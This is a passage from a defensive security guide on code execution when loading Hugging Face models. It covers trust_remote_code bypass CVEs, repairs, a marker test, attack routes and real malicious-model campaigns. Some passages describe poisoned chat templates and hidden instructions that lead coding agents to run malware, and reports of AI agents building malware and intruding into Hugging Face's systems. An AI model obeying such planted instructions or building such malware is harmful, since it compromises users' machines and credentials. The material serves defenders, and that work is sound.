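Some developers misunderstand even the permission setting's basic guarantee. Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face and PyTorch forums for `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`. The GitHub search alone returned more than 13,000 issues and 4,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), so they kept only those with a search term in the title. Two researchers then read the results and kept 612 relevant items: 297 pull requests, 222 issues, 39 Hugging Face discussions, 27 GitHub discussions and 27 Stack Overflow posts.

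Many users in this sample thought that the flag only lets the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with `revision` and believed that pinning a version also grants permission, or that granting permission also pins a version. Others assumed that the flag works the same way in every library and for every model design. Some developers knew that the flag carries a risk but could not tell which files would run or whether anything would isolate them.

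The two researchers often disagreed about which items were relevant, and a senior colleague settled the differences. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper reports no separate score for sorting the items into categories. People tend to post when something has gone wrong, so the study is good evidence that these misunderstandings exist, but it does not reliably show how many users share them.

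The confusion can spread through a model's README. In the model-page discussion *Unused `trust_remote_code` arg*, the user michaelfeil pointed out that a README set the flag although the repository had no custom code, and the person who replied agreed that the flag could be removed. Anyone who had copied the flag from that README would have run whatever code the owner added later, without being asked again.

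In *How to use this without trust_code=True?*, another user, ambrosemcduffy, wanted to avoid the flag because they had sensitive in-house data. A reply said that the flag does not disclose anyone's data and that the model needs it only because Transformers does not yet include the model's design. The user thanked them for the clarification. The flag itself discloses nothing, but the code it permits can read any file the user can read and send it elsewhere, so whether the data is safe depends on what the model's code does.

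### Published failures

These published flaws let custom code bypass the flag. The code could run in all but the last, which only saved it to disk.

| Flaw | Software | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-46517 | LMDeploy | Up to 0.12.3 | 0.13.0 |
| CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM | Before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | From 4.53.0 | 5.5.0 |
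| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers, with the `kernels` package | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804, CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 |

### Libraries that answer for the user

vLLM has an option called `--trust-remote-code`, but two of its files ignored it. One loads the vision part of NVIDIA's Nemotron VL, and the other loads the image processor of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both passed `trust_remote_code=True` to a loading function, exactly as in fault E. OSV's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files Enables RCE* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. An attacker would not have needed access to NVIDIA's or Moonshot's accounts. A repository declares its own model type in `config.json`, so a harmful one could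 presumably have presented itself as either model.

OSV recommends replacing the fixed value with the user's setting and showing a clear error if the model needs custom code. Rapid7 lists the same flaw under a second number, *CVE-2026-4944*, so a scanner may report it twice.

LMDeploy, another program for serving language models, gave users no choice. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's advisory GHSA-9xq9-36w5-q796, LMDeploy's functions for identifying a model's design turned the flag on for every model they fetched. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026) covers the same fault and places the calls in `archs.py` and `utils.py`. GitLab's page from June lists no fix, but OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), updated in late October, lists 0.13.0 as the fixed version.

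The person who reported the LMDeploy flaw later argued that it should be treated as an unsafe default rather than a network attack, because the user chooses which repository to load. They suggested a severity of 5.5, lowering the score because a user has to load the model. The standard formula already accounts for this, and the values they quoted give 7.8, the score GitLab displays. They are right that the flaw makes little difference to someone who wants a particular custom model. It most affects people who load an ordinary model with no custom code, because LMDeploy would have run any Python the model's owner added later.

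A reviewer should search for `trust_remote_code=True` in both the repository and the installed programs that load the model. The search will also find harmless examples in documentation and tests, so the reviewer has to check whether loading the model can run each matching line.

### Paths that never ask

Code can also run because a loading path skips the check. *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a configuration class in vLLM for another NVIDIA model, Nemotron Nano VL. Even when the user had set the flag to `False`, this class read `auto_map` itself, called the Transformers function that downloads and imports custom code, and immediately created an object from the result. An attacker could have published a harmless-looking repository whose `auto_map` pointed to a second repository containing the harmful code.

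vLLM's developers repaired that class in version 0.11.1. A further fix, for CVE-2026-22807, covered the way vLLM handled `auto_map` more generally at start-up. The two fixed `True` values survived both repairs because they were in different files.

#### A permission stored in the model's own settings

Transformers had a comparable flaw in its code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue uses a second model, the detector, to find the points. OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) explains that LightGlue's configuration class read a value for `trust_remote_code` from `config.json` and used it when loading the detector's configuration, so the repository's author could override the user's `False` by writing `true` in that file.

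OSV lists only version 5.2.0 as affected, while the CVE record covers everything before 5.5.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* gives the most useful range, from 4.53.0, which added LightGlue to the library, until the fix in 5.5.0. Red Hat scores the flaw 7.7 and NVD 9.6, partly because they disagree about how difficult the attack is. ZeroPath's *Quick Look* (2026), an AI-generated analysis, reports that the fix also added an automatic rule against using the flag in the library's own model files.

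#### A private field and a downloaded kernel

CVE-2026-4372, the kernel flaw mentioned in connection with pinning, could be exploited without `auto_map`. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, traces the data step by step in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*.

Transformers copied nearly every entry in `config.json` onto its configuration object. One of the object's attributes, `_attn_implementation_internal`, determines which program calculates attention. The leading underscore marks the attribute as internal, but Python does not enforce this, so a downloaded file could set it. If the value looked like the name of a hub repository, Transformers passed it to the separate `kernels` package, which downloaded that repository and imported its Python code. None of these steps checked the trust flag.

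The developers had anticipated part of the danger. When Transformers read a configuration, it replaced the public version of the setting with the user's own choice but left the private version in place. It removed the private version only when saving a configuration, which did not protect users who loaded a stranger's file.

NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, whereas Pluto Security starts the range at 4.56.0. The shorter range is probably right, because Pluto Security identified the release that first connected the configuration field to the kernel loader. If so, a scanner using NVD's range will also flag older installations that never had the flaw. Both sources recommend upgrading to 5.3.0 or later.

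An attack worked only if the user loaded a harmful model and also had the `kernels` package, which is optional but included when Transformers is installed with all its extras. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected Transformers versions in the 27 weeks before the fix. The `kernels` package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many, so most of the Transformers installations probably lacked it and could not be attacked this way.

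Pluto Security argues that the requirement concentrated the risk on servers with graphics cards, which are more valuable and more likely to have the package. That is plausible, but the smaller number is still the better estimate of how many installations were exposed.

Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, 2026, but NVD didn't publish its entry until May 24. For the nearly twelve weeks in between, a tool that checks packages against NVD's entries would not have flagged the vulnerability. Almost three months after the fix, affected versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads.

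### When the check and the import disagree

Diffusers checked whether the user allowed custom code, but it did not base that check on the file it later imported. The library assembles an image generator from several parts, and a repository can supply its own code for connecting them, called a custom pipeline. The `download` function fetched the files and made the permission check. Later, a different part of Diffusers searched the downloaded folder, chose a Python file and imported it.

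In CVE-2026-44827, the two parts handled an empty setting differently. If a user does not request a custom pipeline, the setting has Python's empty value, `None`. The check treated this as meaning there was no custom code. The later step added `.py` to the value and looked for a file called `None.py`. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44827 diffusers* (2026) notes that a repository with this file could have had an ordinary configuration and needed no special arguments from the user. A reviewer who followed only the configuration would have missed the file, which would have shown up in a list of every Python file in the repository.

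CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing, like the version gap in Transformers. The `download` function fetched the configuration, checked it, and then requested the other files separately, so a new commit in between could introduce unchecked code. Zaban and Shani point out that this worked only on a first or forced download, because the function stopped early if all the files were already in the cache. Pinning `revision` to a commit hash would have prevented this too.

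OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) describes three more cases under one number, CVE-2026-44513:

| Where the model was | Where the custom code was | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| A hub repository | A different hub repository | It searched the first repository's list of files |
| A local folder | A hub repository | Local loading never called `download` |
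| A local folder | The same folder | Local loading never called `download` |

The last row matters to anyone who copies models to their own storage, as recommended in the discussion of pinning. In these versions of Diffusers, a local copy lost the protection that the hub version had. OSV advised users who could not yet upgrade to check the folder and its subfolders for unexpected Python files before loading the copy.

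Zaban and Shani reported the two flaws in March 2026, and Hugging Face released Diffusers 0.38.0 on April 30. The new version performs the check in `get_cached_module_file`, which every custom file must pass through before Diffusers imports it. The check applies whether the file came from the hub or the user's disk. All three cases in the table now end in an error.

Transformers had a similar gap for local folders. A repository can include its own text-generation code in a folder called `custom_generate`. Transformers required permission to run this code if it came from the hub, but treated any local folder as trusted. This was unsafe because a model folder on a user's disk has often been downloaded from the internet and can contain the same harmful code. Hugging Face's June 2026 change, mentioned at the start, removed the exception.

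### Code saved before the user agrees

The `custom_generate` feature had another flaw, CVE-2026-80047. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and software makers disclose vulnerabilities, described it in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk*, published on September 1, 2026. Transformers copied the generation code into its cache of Python modules before asking the user for permission. If the user refused, the code did not run, but it stayed on the disk.

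The flaw affects versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, and Hugging Face fixed it in 5.17.0, released on September 9. In versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6, an ordinary `from_pretrained` call was enough to save the file. From 5.0.0 onwards, the user also had to request custom generation. CERT/CC revised its note on September 24, so the original note's version range (4.49.0 to 5.8.1) and its statement that no fix was available are out of date.

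CERT/CC warns that Transformers might run the leftover file during a later load that the user does trust. Hugging Face replies that a different repository or version cannot pick up the file by accident, because the cache path contains the commit hash of the source repository. The company has asked for a demonstration of the attack. It rates the flaw 4.3 out of 10 and rejects the score of 7.8 that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added to the record.

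Hugging Face has the better argument on the evidence published so far. A score of 7.8 implies that the attacker gains full control of files and data. That would require running the code, which CERT/CC accepts the permission check still prevented. An unwanted file is still a nuisance on a shared or closely monitored machine. Users who cannot upgrade can delete the folder `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` without losing any downloaded weights, and Transformers will rebuild it when needed.

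### One check, where the import happens

Developers of loading code can avoid most of these flaws by checking permission once, in the function that imports custom code, against the exact file it is about to import. The outline below compares this with the old approach in Diffusers, using invented function names.

```python
# Weak: the check and the import decide separately what counts as code
if config_names_code(repo) and not allowed:
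    raise PermissionError("Custom code is not permitted.")
run(find_code(download(repo)))

# Better: one decision, about the file that will run
def run_custom_file(repo, commit, name, allowed):
    if not allowed:
        raise PermissionError(f"{repo}/{name} is not permitted.")
    run(download(repo, commit, name))
```

The better version prompts the user before it downloads, so a file that the user refuses never reaches the disk. It also takes a commit hash, so a second version lookup like the one in Transformers cannot change the file after the user has agreed. If every loading path has to call `run_custom_file`, a developer who adds a new path cannot forget the check. Developers can easily forget it when each path needs its own check, as happened in vLLM, where they had to repair one path after another.

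Transformers also has a function called `get_cached_module_file`, and CERT/CC identifies the call to it as the step that saved the generation code too early. If that function had contained the check, as the Diffusers version now does, no other part of the library could have used it to save code before the check ran.

Even a well-placed check is useless if `allowed` comes from the wrong source. The value should come from the user and pass unchanged through every nested call, but LightGlue took it from the repository and the two vLLM files hard-coded it. The check also has to cover every way of turning downloaded data into code, including kernel packages and object builders such as Hydra's.

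### Repairing fault E

For a library, passing the user's setting on to the second model is the right repair. It would change nothing in fault E, because anyone who loads `HeronModel` has already turned the flag on and the encoder would always inherit `True`. The author can ask a separate question instead:

```python
@classmethod
def from_pretrained(cls, *args, trust_encoder_code=False, **kwargs):
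    model = super().from_pretrained(*args, **kwargs)
    model.encoder = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
        "example-lab/heron-encoder",
        revision="<full commit hash>",             # C repaired
        trust_remote_code=trust_encoder_code,      # E repaired
    )
    return model
```

With the default setting, Transformers stops with an error if the encoder needs custom code. Users who have read that code at the pinned commit can set `trust_encoder_code=True`. If Transformers already includes the encoder's architecture, the author can drop the new argument and set the flag to `False`.

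The repair depends on the author's good faith. Once the user has allowed `HeronModel` to run, its code could ignore the new argument or download and run files without using Transformers. The separate question helps users of an honestly written model see what they are agreeing to, but only a sandbox can restrain code that bypasses the question.

### Testing the flag with a harmless marker

A reviewer can test the flag with a small model folder whose only custom code leaves a visible trace. The folder `marker-model` contains two files:

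```python
# ---- marker-model/marker_config.py ----
from pathlib import Path
from transformers import PreTrainedConfig

Path("marker_ran.txt").touch()      # creates an empty file

class MarkerConfig(PreTrainedConfig):
    model_type = "marker-test"
```

```json
{
  "model_type": "marker-test",
  "auto_map": {"AutoConfig": "marker_config.MarkerConfig"}
}
```

The second file is `config.json`. A short script next to the folder tries to load it:

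```python
# ---- test_flag.py ----
import sys
from pathlib import Path
from transformers import AutoConfig

marker = Path("marker_ran.txt")
marker.unlink(missing_ok=True)      # removes the trace of an earlier run

try:
    AutoConfig.from_pretrained(
        "./marker-model", trust_remote_code=(sys.argv[1] == "on")
    )
except Exception as error:
    print("Loading stopped:", error)

print("Marker ran:", marker.exists())
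```

The reviewer first runs `python test_flag.py on`, which should end with `Marker ran: True`. This shows that the test can detect custom code. Without this run, a misspelt file name would give the same result as a working flag. The reviewer then runs `python test_flag.py off`, which should report that loading stopped and end with `Marker ran: False`. The marker is better evidence than the error message because Python can run a file before the load fails. The reviewer can also check that the refused file was not saved by searching the module cache for `marker_config.py` after the second run. The first run leaves a copy there, so the reviewer needs to delete the cache folder between the two runs.

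To test fault E, the reviewer copies the invented repository, replaces `"example-lab/heron-encoder"` with the full path of the marker folder, and loads the copy in a sandbox with the main flag on. The trace file appears with the original code. With the repaired code, it should appear only if the reviewer also sets `trust_encoder_code=True`. Both versions end in an error because the marker folder has no model to load, so the reviewer judges the result only by whether the trace file appears.

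A successful test covers only the code path it used. For example, vLLM 0.17.1 might well pass with the marker model and still run untrusted code from a repository labelled as Nemotron VL. The reviewer should repeat the test with the program that will serve the model, using both a hub repository and a local folder if users will load from both. The reviewer should also compare the installed versions with the table of published failures.

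The tests are worth running again after an upgrade. Transformers versions 4.52 to 4.56.2 requested permission before fetching `custom_generate` code, but version 4.57.0 fetched the code first.

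## How an honest author's code can be turned into an attack

A reviewer traces one of the six faults in the invented repository to a consequence by working out how an outsider could take control of something the code relies on, and which users would then run the outsider's code.

Siddiq and colleagues describe three attack scenarios. In a malicious fork, an attacker copies a harmless model, adds harmful code and publishes the result as an improved version. In an account compromise, an attacker takes over a trusted maintainer's account and changes the original repository. In an interception, an attacker alters the code between the repository and the user, for example on a mirror or in a local cache.

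In all three scenarios, the attacker changes Python code. The paper adds that models with honest mistakes are "soft targets for downstream exploitation", but it does not describe how an attack on one would proceed. The table describes such an attack on the invented repository.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who runs the attacker's code | What breaks the route | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
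| Using a leaked write token (A) | A working token that can change files users load | Everyone who loads the newest files | Revoking the token | Compromised account |
| Taking over a package or a second model (B, C, E) | Control of the package or the model's repository | New installations (B) or every online load (C) | An exact version and hash, or a commit hash | Compromised account |
| Altering a data file in a copy (D, F) | Any account on the hub | People who choose the copy | A loader that never runs data as code | Malicious fork |
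| Poisoning a cache or mirror | Write access to the folder or server | Everyone who loads from it | Comparing files with hashes recorded at the review | Interception |

### Leaked write tokens

Suppose the token in fault A belonged to the author's Hugging Face account and had write access. Anyone who found it could upload a new `modeling_heron.py` under the author's name, and every user without a pinned version would run that file the next time they loaded the model. They would see no permission prompt, because Heron has always needed custom code and their scripts already turn on the trust flag.

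Legitimate custom code makes a repository a better target because an attacker who takes over the repository can reach more people. If the model had no custom code, the attacker could add a Python file and an `auto_map` entry, but Transformers would ignore them for any user who had left `trust_remote_code` off.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied by the model's provider, a far higher share than across all the hub's repositories. They also showed that tampered model code can make a model leak the private data used to fine-tune it, even if the training machine has no internet connection.

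The token in fault A actually gives access to a storage bucket. Pinning the model would not protect users whose tokeniser still fetches a file from that bucket, because the commit hash covers only the repository. Revoking the token prevents further changes in both cases but does not undo changes already made.

### Hijacked packages and second models

To exploit fault B, an attacker needs the right to publish `heron-kernels`, either by taking over a maintainer's account or by registering the name if nobody has. A researcher who already has the package installed would be safe for now, but a company that builds a fresh container every night would install the attacker's version in its next build.

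Faults C and E are much worse together than apart. The table shows what an attacker who controls `heron-encoder` could change for users of Heron:

| | Encoder not pinned (C) | Encoder pinned |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust flag on (E)** | Weights, settings and Python code | Nothing |
| **Trust flag off** | Weights and settings | Nothing |

With the flag off, Transformers should not run any Python the attacker adds. The attacker could still make the encoder give wrong results, or exploit a flaw in how an installed library handles settings. Pinning the encoder, which repairs C, blocks both, so an author with time for only one of the two repairs should choose that one.

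Registering an abandoned account name has the same effect on users as compromising an account. But the attacker has not stolen an account, so checking the login records of the author's account would not reveal the attack.

### Altered data files

An attacker can also publish a copy of Heron with only a data file changed (`config.json` for fault D or `vocab.pkl` for fault F). A careful user might compare the copy's Python files with the original's, find no difference and turn on the trust flag.

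Pinning does not help here, because the copy is harmful from its first commit. Only a change to the loader removes the flaw. Users who have pinned an old version of the author's code keep the flaw until they update the pin.

If the unsafe loader is part of an installed library, as it was in NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok, the attack does not need the trust flag. The kernel flaw in Transformers worked similarly. Pluto Security points out that the dangerous field could be mistaken for a performance setting, so even a careful reader of the configuration might accept it. Library fixes also reach users slowly. Weekly downloads of the fixed Transformers versions overtook those of the vulnerable ones only on April 5, 2026, 32 days after the fix.

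### Poisoned caches and mirrors

Research groups often share one cache folder on a server so that each model takes up disk space only once. If every account can write to that folder, an intruder who controls one account can edit a cached Python file, and other users who load the model will run the edited code with their own permissions. The attack works without a network connection, and it works even on users who have pinned the model to a commit, because Transformers does not normally check cached files against the commit hash.

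A mirror puts its operator in the same position. Encrypted connections normally prevent anyone else from changing a download in transit, but authors sometimes turn off certificate checks to get past a company's proxy server. A reviewer who finds such a line should treat it as a seventh fault, since it lets anyone on the network path replace the file. An intruder inside the hub's own systems might also be able to replace it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) recounts a break-in by an AI agent in July 2026.

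To detect changed files, the reviewer hashes each file during the review, stores the hashes where ordinary users cannot edit them, and checks the files against them before the code runs. The hashes have to come from the original repository, because hashes taken from files an attacker had already altered would still match those files.

### Estimating the exposure

A rough estimate helps an author decide how urgent a repair is. Suppose users load a model 12,000 times a day, 80% of those loads have no pinned version, and an attacker's code stays in the repository for six hours. If loads are spread evenly over the day:

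exposed loads = loads per day × share exposed × hours live ÷ 24

= 12,000 × 0.80 × 6 ÷ 24 = 2,400

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the inputs are invented.

| Situation | Calculation | Exposed loads |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of loads unpinned, six hours | 12,000 × 0.80 × 6 ÷ 24 | 2,400 |
| 20% of loads unpinned, six hours | 12,000 × 0.20 × 6 ÷ 24 | 600 |
| 80% of loads unpinned, three days | 12,000 × 0.80 × 72 ÷ 24 | 28,800 |
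| Attack through the unpinned encoder (C), six hours | 12,000 × 1.00 × 6 ÷ 24 | 3,000 |
| Attack through the package (B), 5% of loads on new machines, six hours | 12,000 × 0.05 × 6 ÷ 24 | 150 |

If enough users pin the model to cut the unpinned share from 80% to 20%, exposure falls by three-quarters. Pinning the model doesn't help if the attacker takes over `heron-encoder`, because Heron's own code requests the newest version of it for everyone. Adding one commit hash to `modeling_heron.py` would eliminate those 3,000 exposed loads, except among users who had pinned Heron before the fix.

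The figure for the package is small, but a bad release stays installed on those 150 machines after its maintainers withdraw it. A user who pins the attacker's commit during the six hours will also keep loading it after the author has cleaned the repository.

The 2,400 loads could come from far fewer people or machines, because one automated test server might account for hundreds of them. A single load on a machine with access to a company's cloud account could also do more damage than all the rest. The attacker can choose to strike during the busiest hours. The estimate is useful for comparing repairs, but it cannot predict the number of victims.

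### Fake models on Hugging Face

In most of the model hub attacks that researchers have reported, the attackers published harmful repositories from their own accounts and made them look like well-known models, rather than relying on an honest author's mistake.

The repository `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and became the top trending repository on Hugging Face in May 2026. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its README instructed users to download the files and run a script themselves, so the attack did not depend on loading a model. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords and browser sessions.

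The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that fitted one of two auto-generated patterns. If the attackers produced most of the downloads, the total is poor evidence of how many people a clumsy attack can reach, although Pluto Security later cited it as a sign of that.

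The script fetched its commands from a public website where anyone can post text, so the attackers could change what it did without touching the repository. Pinning to a commit hash would have kept the script from changing, but not the commands it fetched. This matters for honest authors because, with faults B and C, what their code does can also change without any change to the repository.

The fake Qwen2 models of autumn 2026 used load-time code. According to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Pluto Security found that 31 repositories from seven accounts posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. If a user had turned on the trust flag, the repository's Python ran before any model loaded and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control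 of the machine.

These repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 of a single repository that contained no model. Pluto Security warns that a download does not necessarily mean an infection, but there is other evidence of real victims. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and the researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment.

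In November, a fake Llama model used `auto_map` to run code that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of work by the security company JFrog, reports that an AI agent built and uploaded the model. The agent then exposed its own keys in a test run. Hugging Face disabled all 13 related repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of another victim.

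Other attackers used model repositories only as advertising. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a late-November campaign that used 3,501 Spaces and at least 201 model repositories. Victims ended up on an outside website with instructions to paste a command into Windows.

### Five files among 3.27 million repositories

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026 found five with harmful files in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. The five had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people may have been affected. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*,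 put total downloads at 2,807 a day later. By then Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one was still available from Ollama, another site for downloading models.

One harmful repository in 655,000 is an encouraging rate, but it applies only to this kind of attack. According to Faisal, 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so the rate among those is about one in 45,000. The count does not cover harmful Python code or repositories that Hugging Face had already removed.

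Two of the five files came from an account called Mir2k and had a Windows program attached after the model's weights, in a part of the file that model-loading software does not read. On November 26 the account changed the files' chat templates, the small programs that arrange a conversation into the text a model reads. The new templates made the model begin each answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the hidden program. The other three files added hidden instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

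Mir2k published the models days before changing the templates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that earlier downloads contained the hidden program but not the command to start it. A reviewer who read only the original template would have found nothing wrong. A user who had pinned that version would not have received the changed one, so pinning can help even when the author is the attacker.

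### Takeovers of honest projects

The best-known takeover of a package close to model loading was of `ultralytics`, the package behind the YOLO object-detection models. In December 2024, attackers broke into the project's automated release process and published two versions that contained a cryptocurrency miner. Days later, they used a PyPI token that the project had not revoked to publish two more.

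YOLOv5's requirements file sets no maximum version for `ultralytics`, so it would have allowed all four compromised releases. The attackers exploited the release process, not a fault in YOLOv5's loading code. But anyone who loaded YOLOv5 through PyTorch Hub on a new machine while one of those releases was the latest could have installed the miner without typing an installation command. Pinning an exact version with a hash would have kept the miner out.

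Leaked tokens have enabled larger attacks elsewhere. In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole credentials from JavaScript developers and used their publishing tokens to release malicious versions of their packages. It infected more than 500 packages on npm, the main site for JavaScript software. Hugging Face write tokens, like those Ayrey's team found in public datasets, grant the same kind of access.

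The evidence for abandoned names and altered data files is weaker, because Unit 42 described both routes but reported no real attacks through either. The opportunities for attack are well documented, but none of the incidents above is a confirmed case of an attacker exploiting a load-time fault left by an honest model author.

### How much the lack of reports proves

If attackers often exploited such faults, somebody would probably have published an example. Security companies constantly search the hubs and gain customers by announcing what they find. A harmful change to a popular model would also be hard to hide, because it would reach thousands of machines within hours. Attackers can more easily create a fake Qwen2 repository, which needs a free account and doesn't depend on finding someone else's mistake.

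Even so, several known attacks went unnoticed for a long time or were found by luck. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two harmful pickle models that had apparently been online for more than eight months. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) covers a fake model that was downloaded 108 times in three days without being flagged by any of the hub's scanners. They also missed the most popular fake Qwen2 model of the autumn. Pluto Security discovered the first wave of that campaign because the attacker had left backup files in a test account.

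These were complete fakes, which should be easier to recognise than a takeover. If an attacker hijacks a package that a model installs, the model's repository does not change, so a scan of the hub will not detect the attack. If the attacker uses a stolen token, the commit appears under the owner's name, and the attacker can restore the old file afterwards. A victim whose cloud password leaks may never connect the leak with a model that loaded normally weeks earlier.

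The published record probably also overrepresents noisy attacks. A cryptocurrency miner slows a machine down for as long as it runs, and the nine machines that Pluto Security observed stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator intervened. Code that copies a few credentials can finish in a second and leave the machine working normally. The lack of reports is therefore fair evidence against frequent, large attacks through honest authors' code, but little evidence against small or quiet ones.

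A reviewer with limited time should begin with faults A, B and C, because attackers already steal tokens and take over packages in other software and could use the same methods on model repositories. Faults D and F can usually wait a little longer. But if the code belongs to a library that opens other people's models, those two should come first, because anyone with a hub account can supply the data.

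## Running static checks and reading their results

Bandit alone would flag five of the six faults in the invented repository, and a reviewer can write a rule for the sixth in a few lines. But Bandit's highest-ranked finding would be in `export_old.py`, which never runs when the model loads. Running the tools on a small repository is quick, and most of the work is deciding which results matter.

### What each kind of tool inspects

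Bandit is a linter, a program that searches source code for questionable patterns. According to *Bandit*, the project page of its maintainer, PyCQA, the program turns each file into a syntax tree, in which every assignment, import and function call is a separate node, and runs small tests on the nodes. It does not flag the word `eval` in a comment, because comments are not in the tree. Each test covers little more than one node, so Bandit reports fault D without checking who can edit the configuration.

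Semgrep searches code for patterns that are themselves written like code. *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents rules for machine-learning projects. One rule matches calls to NumPy's `load` function that set `allow_pickle` to `True` or to any nonzero whole number, which Python treats as true. Anyone who can read Python can quickly learn to write such a rule.

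CodeQL follows data through a program. A typical security query defines where untrusted data enters and which functions are dangerous, then searches for a path from the data to those functions. CodeQL's *Code injection* describes a query that reports a call to `eval` only if user input, such as a parameter in a web request, can reach it.

YARA searches files for text and byte sequences that its rules associate with malware or particular file types. Siddiq and colleagues started with 70 public collections of rules but could use only 25, which contained 7,657 rules, because the others were out of date for their version of YARA.

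Secret scanners, described earlier, search for credentials. PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit mainly inspect saved model files, looking for instructions that would call dangerous functions when a program opens the file.

### Which tools would flag faults A to F

| Fault | Bandit | Semgrep | Other scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: token in the file | B105, low severity | Only with a rule that fits the token | Secret scanner, if it recognises the token |
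| B: package installed during import | B603, low severity | With a custom rule | None |
| C: second model not pinned | B615, medium severity | With a custom rule | None |
| D: `eval` on a setting | B307, medium severity | Yes | None |
| E: trust flag fixed to `True` | No rule | With a custom rule | None |
| F: unrestricted pickle | B301, medium severity | Yes | Model-file scanner, but only if `vocab.pkl` contains harmful code |

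The table comes from comparing the listing with the tools' published rules, not from running the tools. The Bandit column is for version 1.9.4, released in February 2026 and still the newest version in late November. The Semgrep column is for the public rules that produced matches in the study by Siddiq and colleagues, and other rule sets may cover more.

For fault B, Bandit reports only that the code starts another program. Bandit's list of rules, *Test Plugins*, has no rule for installing packages or for the trust flag. It does include B605, which covers commands run through a shell and would match `export_old.py`. Siddiq and colleagues list B605 among the high-severity findings on two hubs, while none of the six faults is rated above medium. A reviewer who sorts the report by severity will therefore start with `export_old.py`, the only script that never runs when the model is loaded.

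CodeQL would probably report none of the six faults. Its *Uncontrolled command line* query recommends fixed text for commands, and the command in fault B is fixed apart from the path to Python. In faults D and F, the data comes from files in the repository, which the standard queries probably do not treat as user input. A custom query could treat them that way, but it would have to follow `attention_scale` from `config.json` through the Transformers library to the model class, and CodeQL can lose track of data inside a library. In a 2024 GitHub discussion, a user asked why CodeQL had missed a database flaw that Bandit found. The reply was that CodeQL had no description of pandas, the data-analysis library the data passed through.

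#### What B615 accepts

Bandit added rule B615 in version 1.8.6, the version that Siddiq and colleagues used. The developers explain their reasoning in RedDotRocket's *Silent Injection*. The rule rejects references to pull requests, such as `refs/pr/1`, as well as the branches and tags mentioned earlier.

Bandit 1.9.4 made rule B615 less strict. The release notes in *python3-bandit* (Anavi, 2026) describe a fix for false alarms when the revision is a variable. This helps developers who keep their commit hashes in one place, but Bandit will now presumably also accept a variable that contains `"main"`, so the reviewer has to look up the variable's value. B615's documentation also mentions only `revision`, so a call that pins the weights but takes its Python code from another repository would probably pass.

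#### When B614 is out of date

Rule B614 covers `torch.load`, so it does not apply to fault F. According to Bandit's *B614*, the rule flags any call without `weights_only=True`. In Bandit issue 1293, the user Chris-tpt pointed out that PyTorch has used this setting by default since version 2.6, so many findings are false alarms on newer installations. But a model's author cannot know which version every user has, so the setting is still worth writing out.

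A call that satisfies B614 can still be unsafe if PyTorch itself has a flaw. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a checkpoint that could corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even with `weights_only=True`. Bandit does not check which version of PyTorch is installed, so the reviewer needs to check the installed packages separately.

### Writing rules for the gaps

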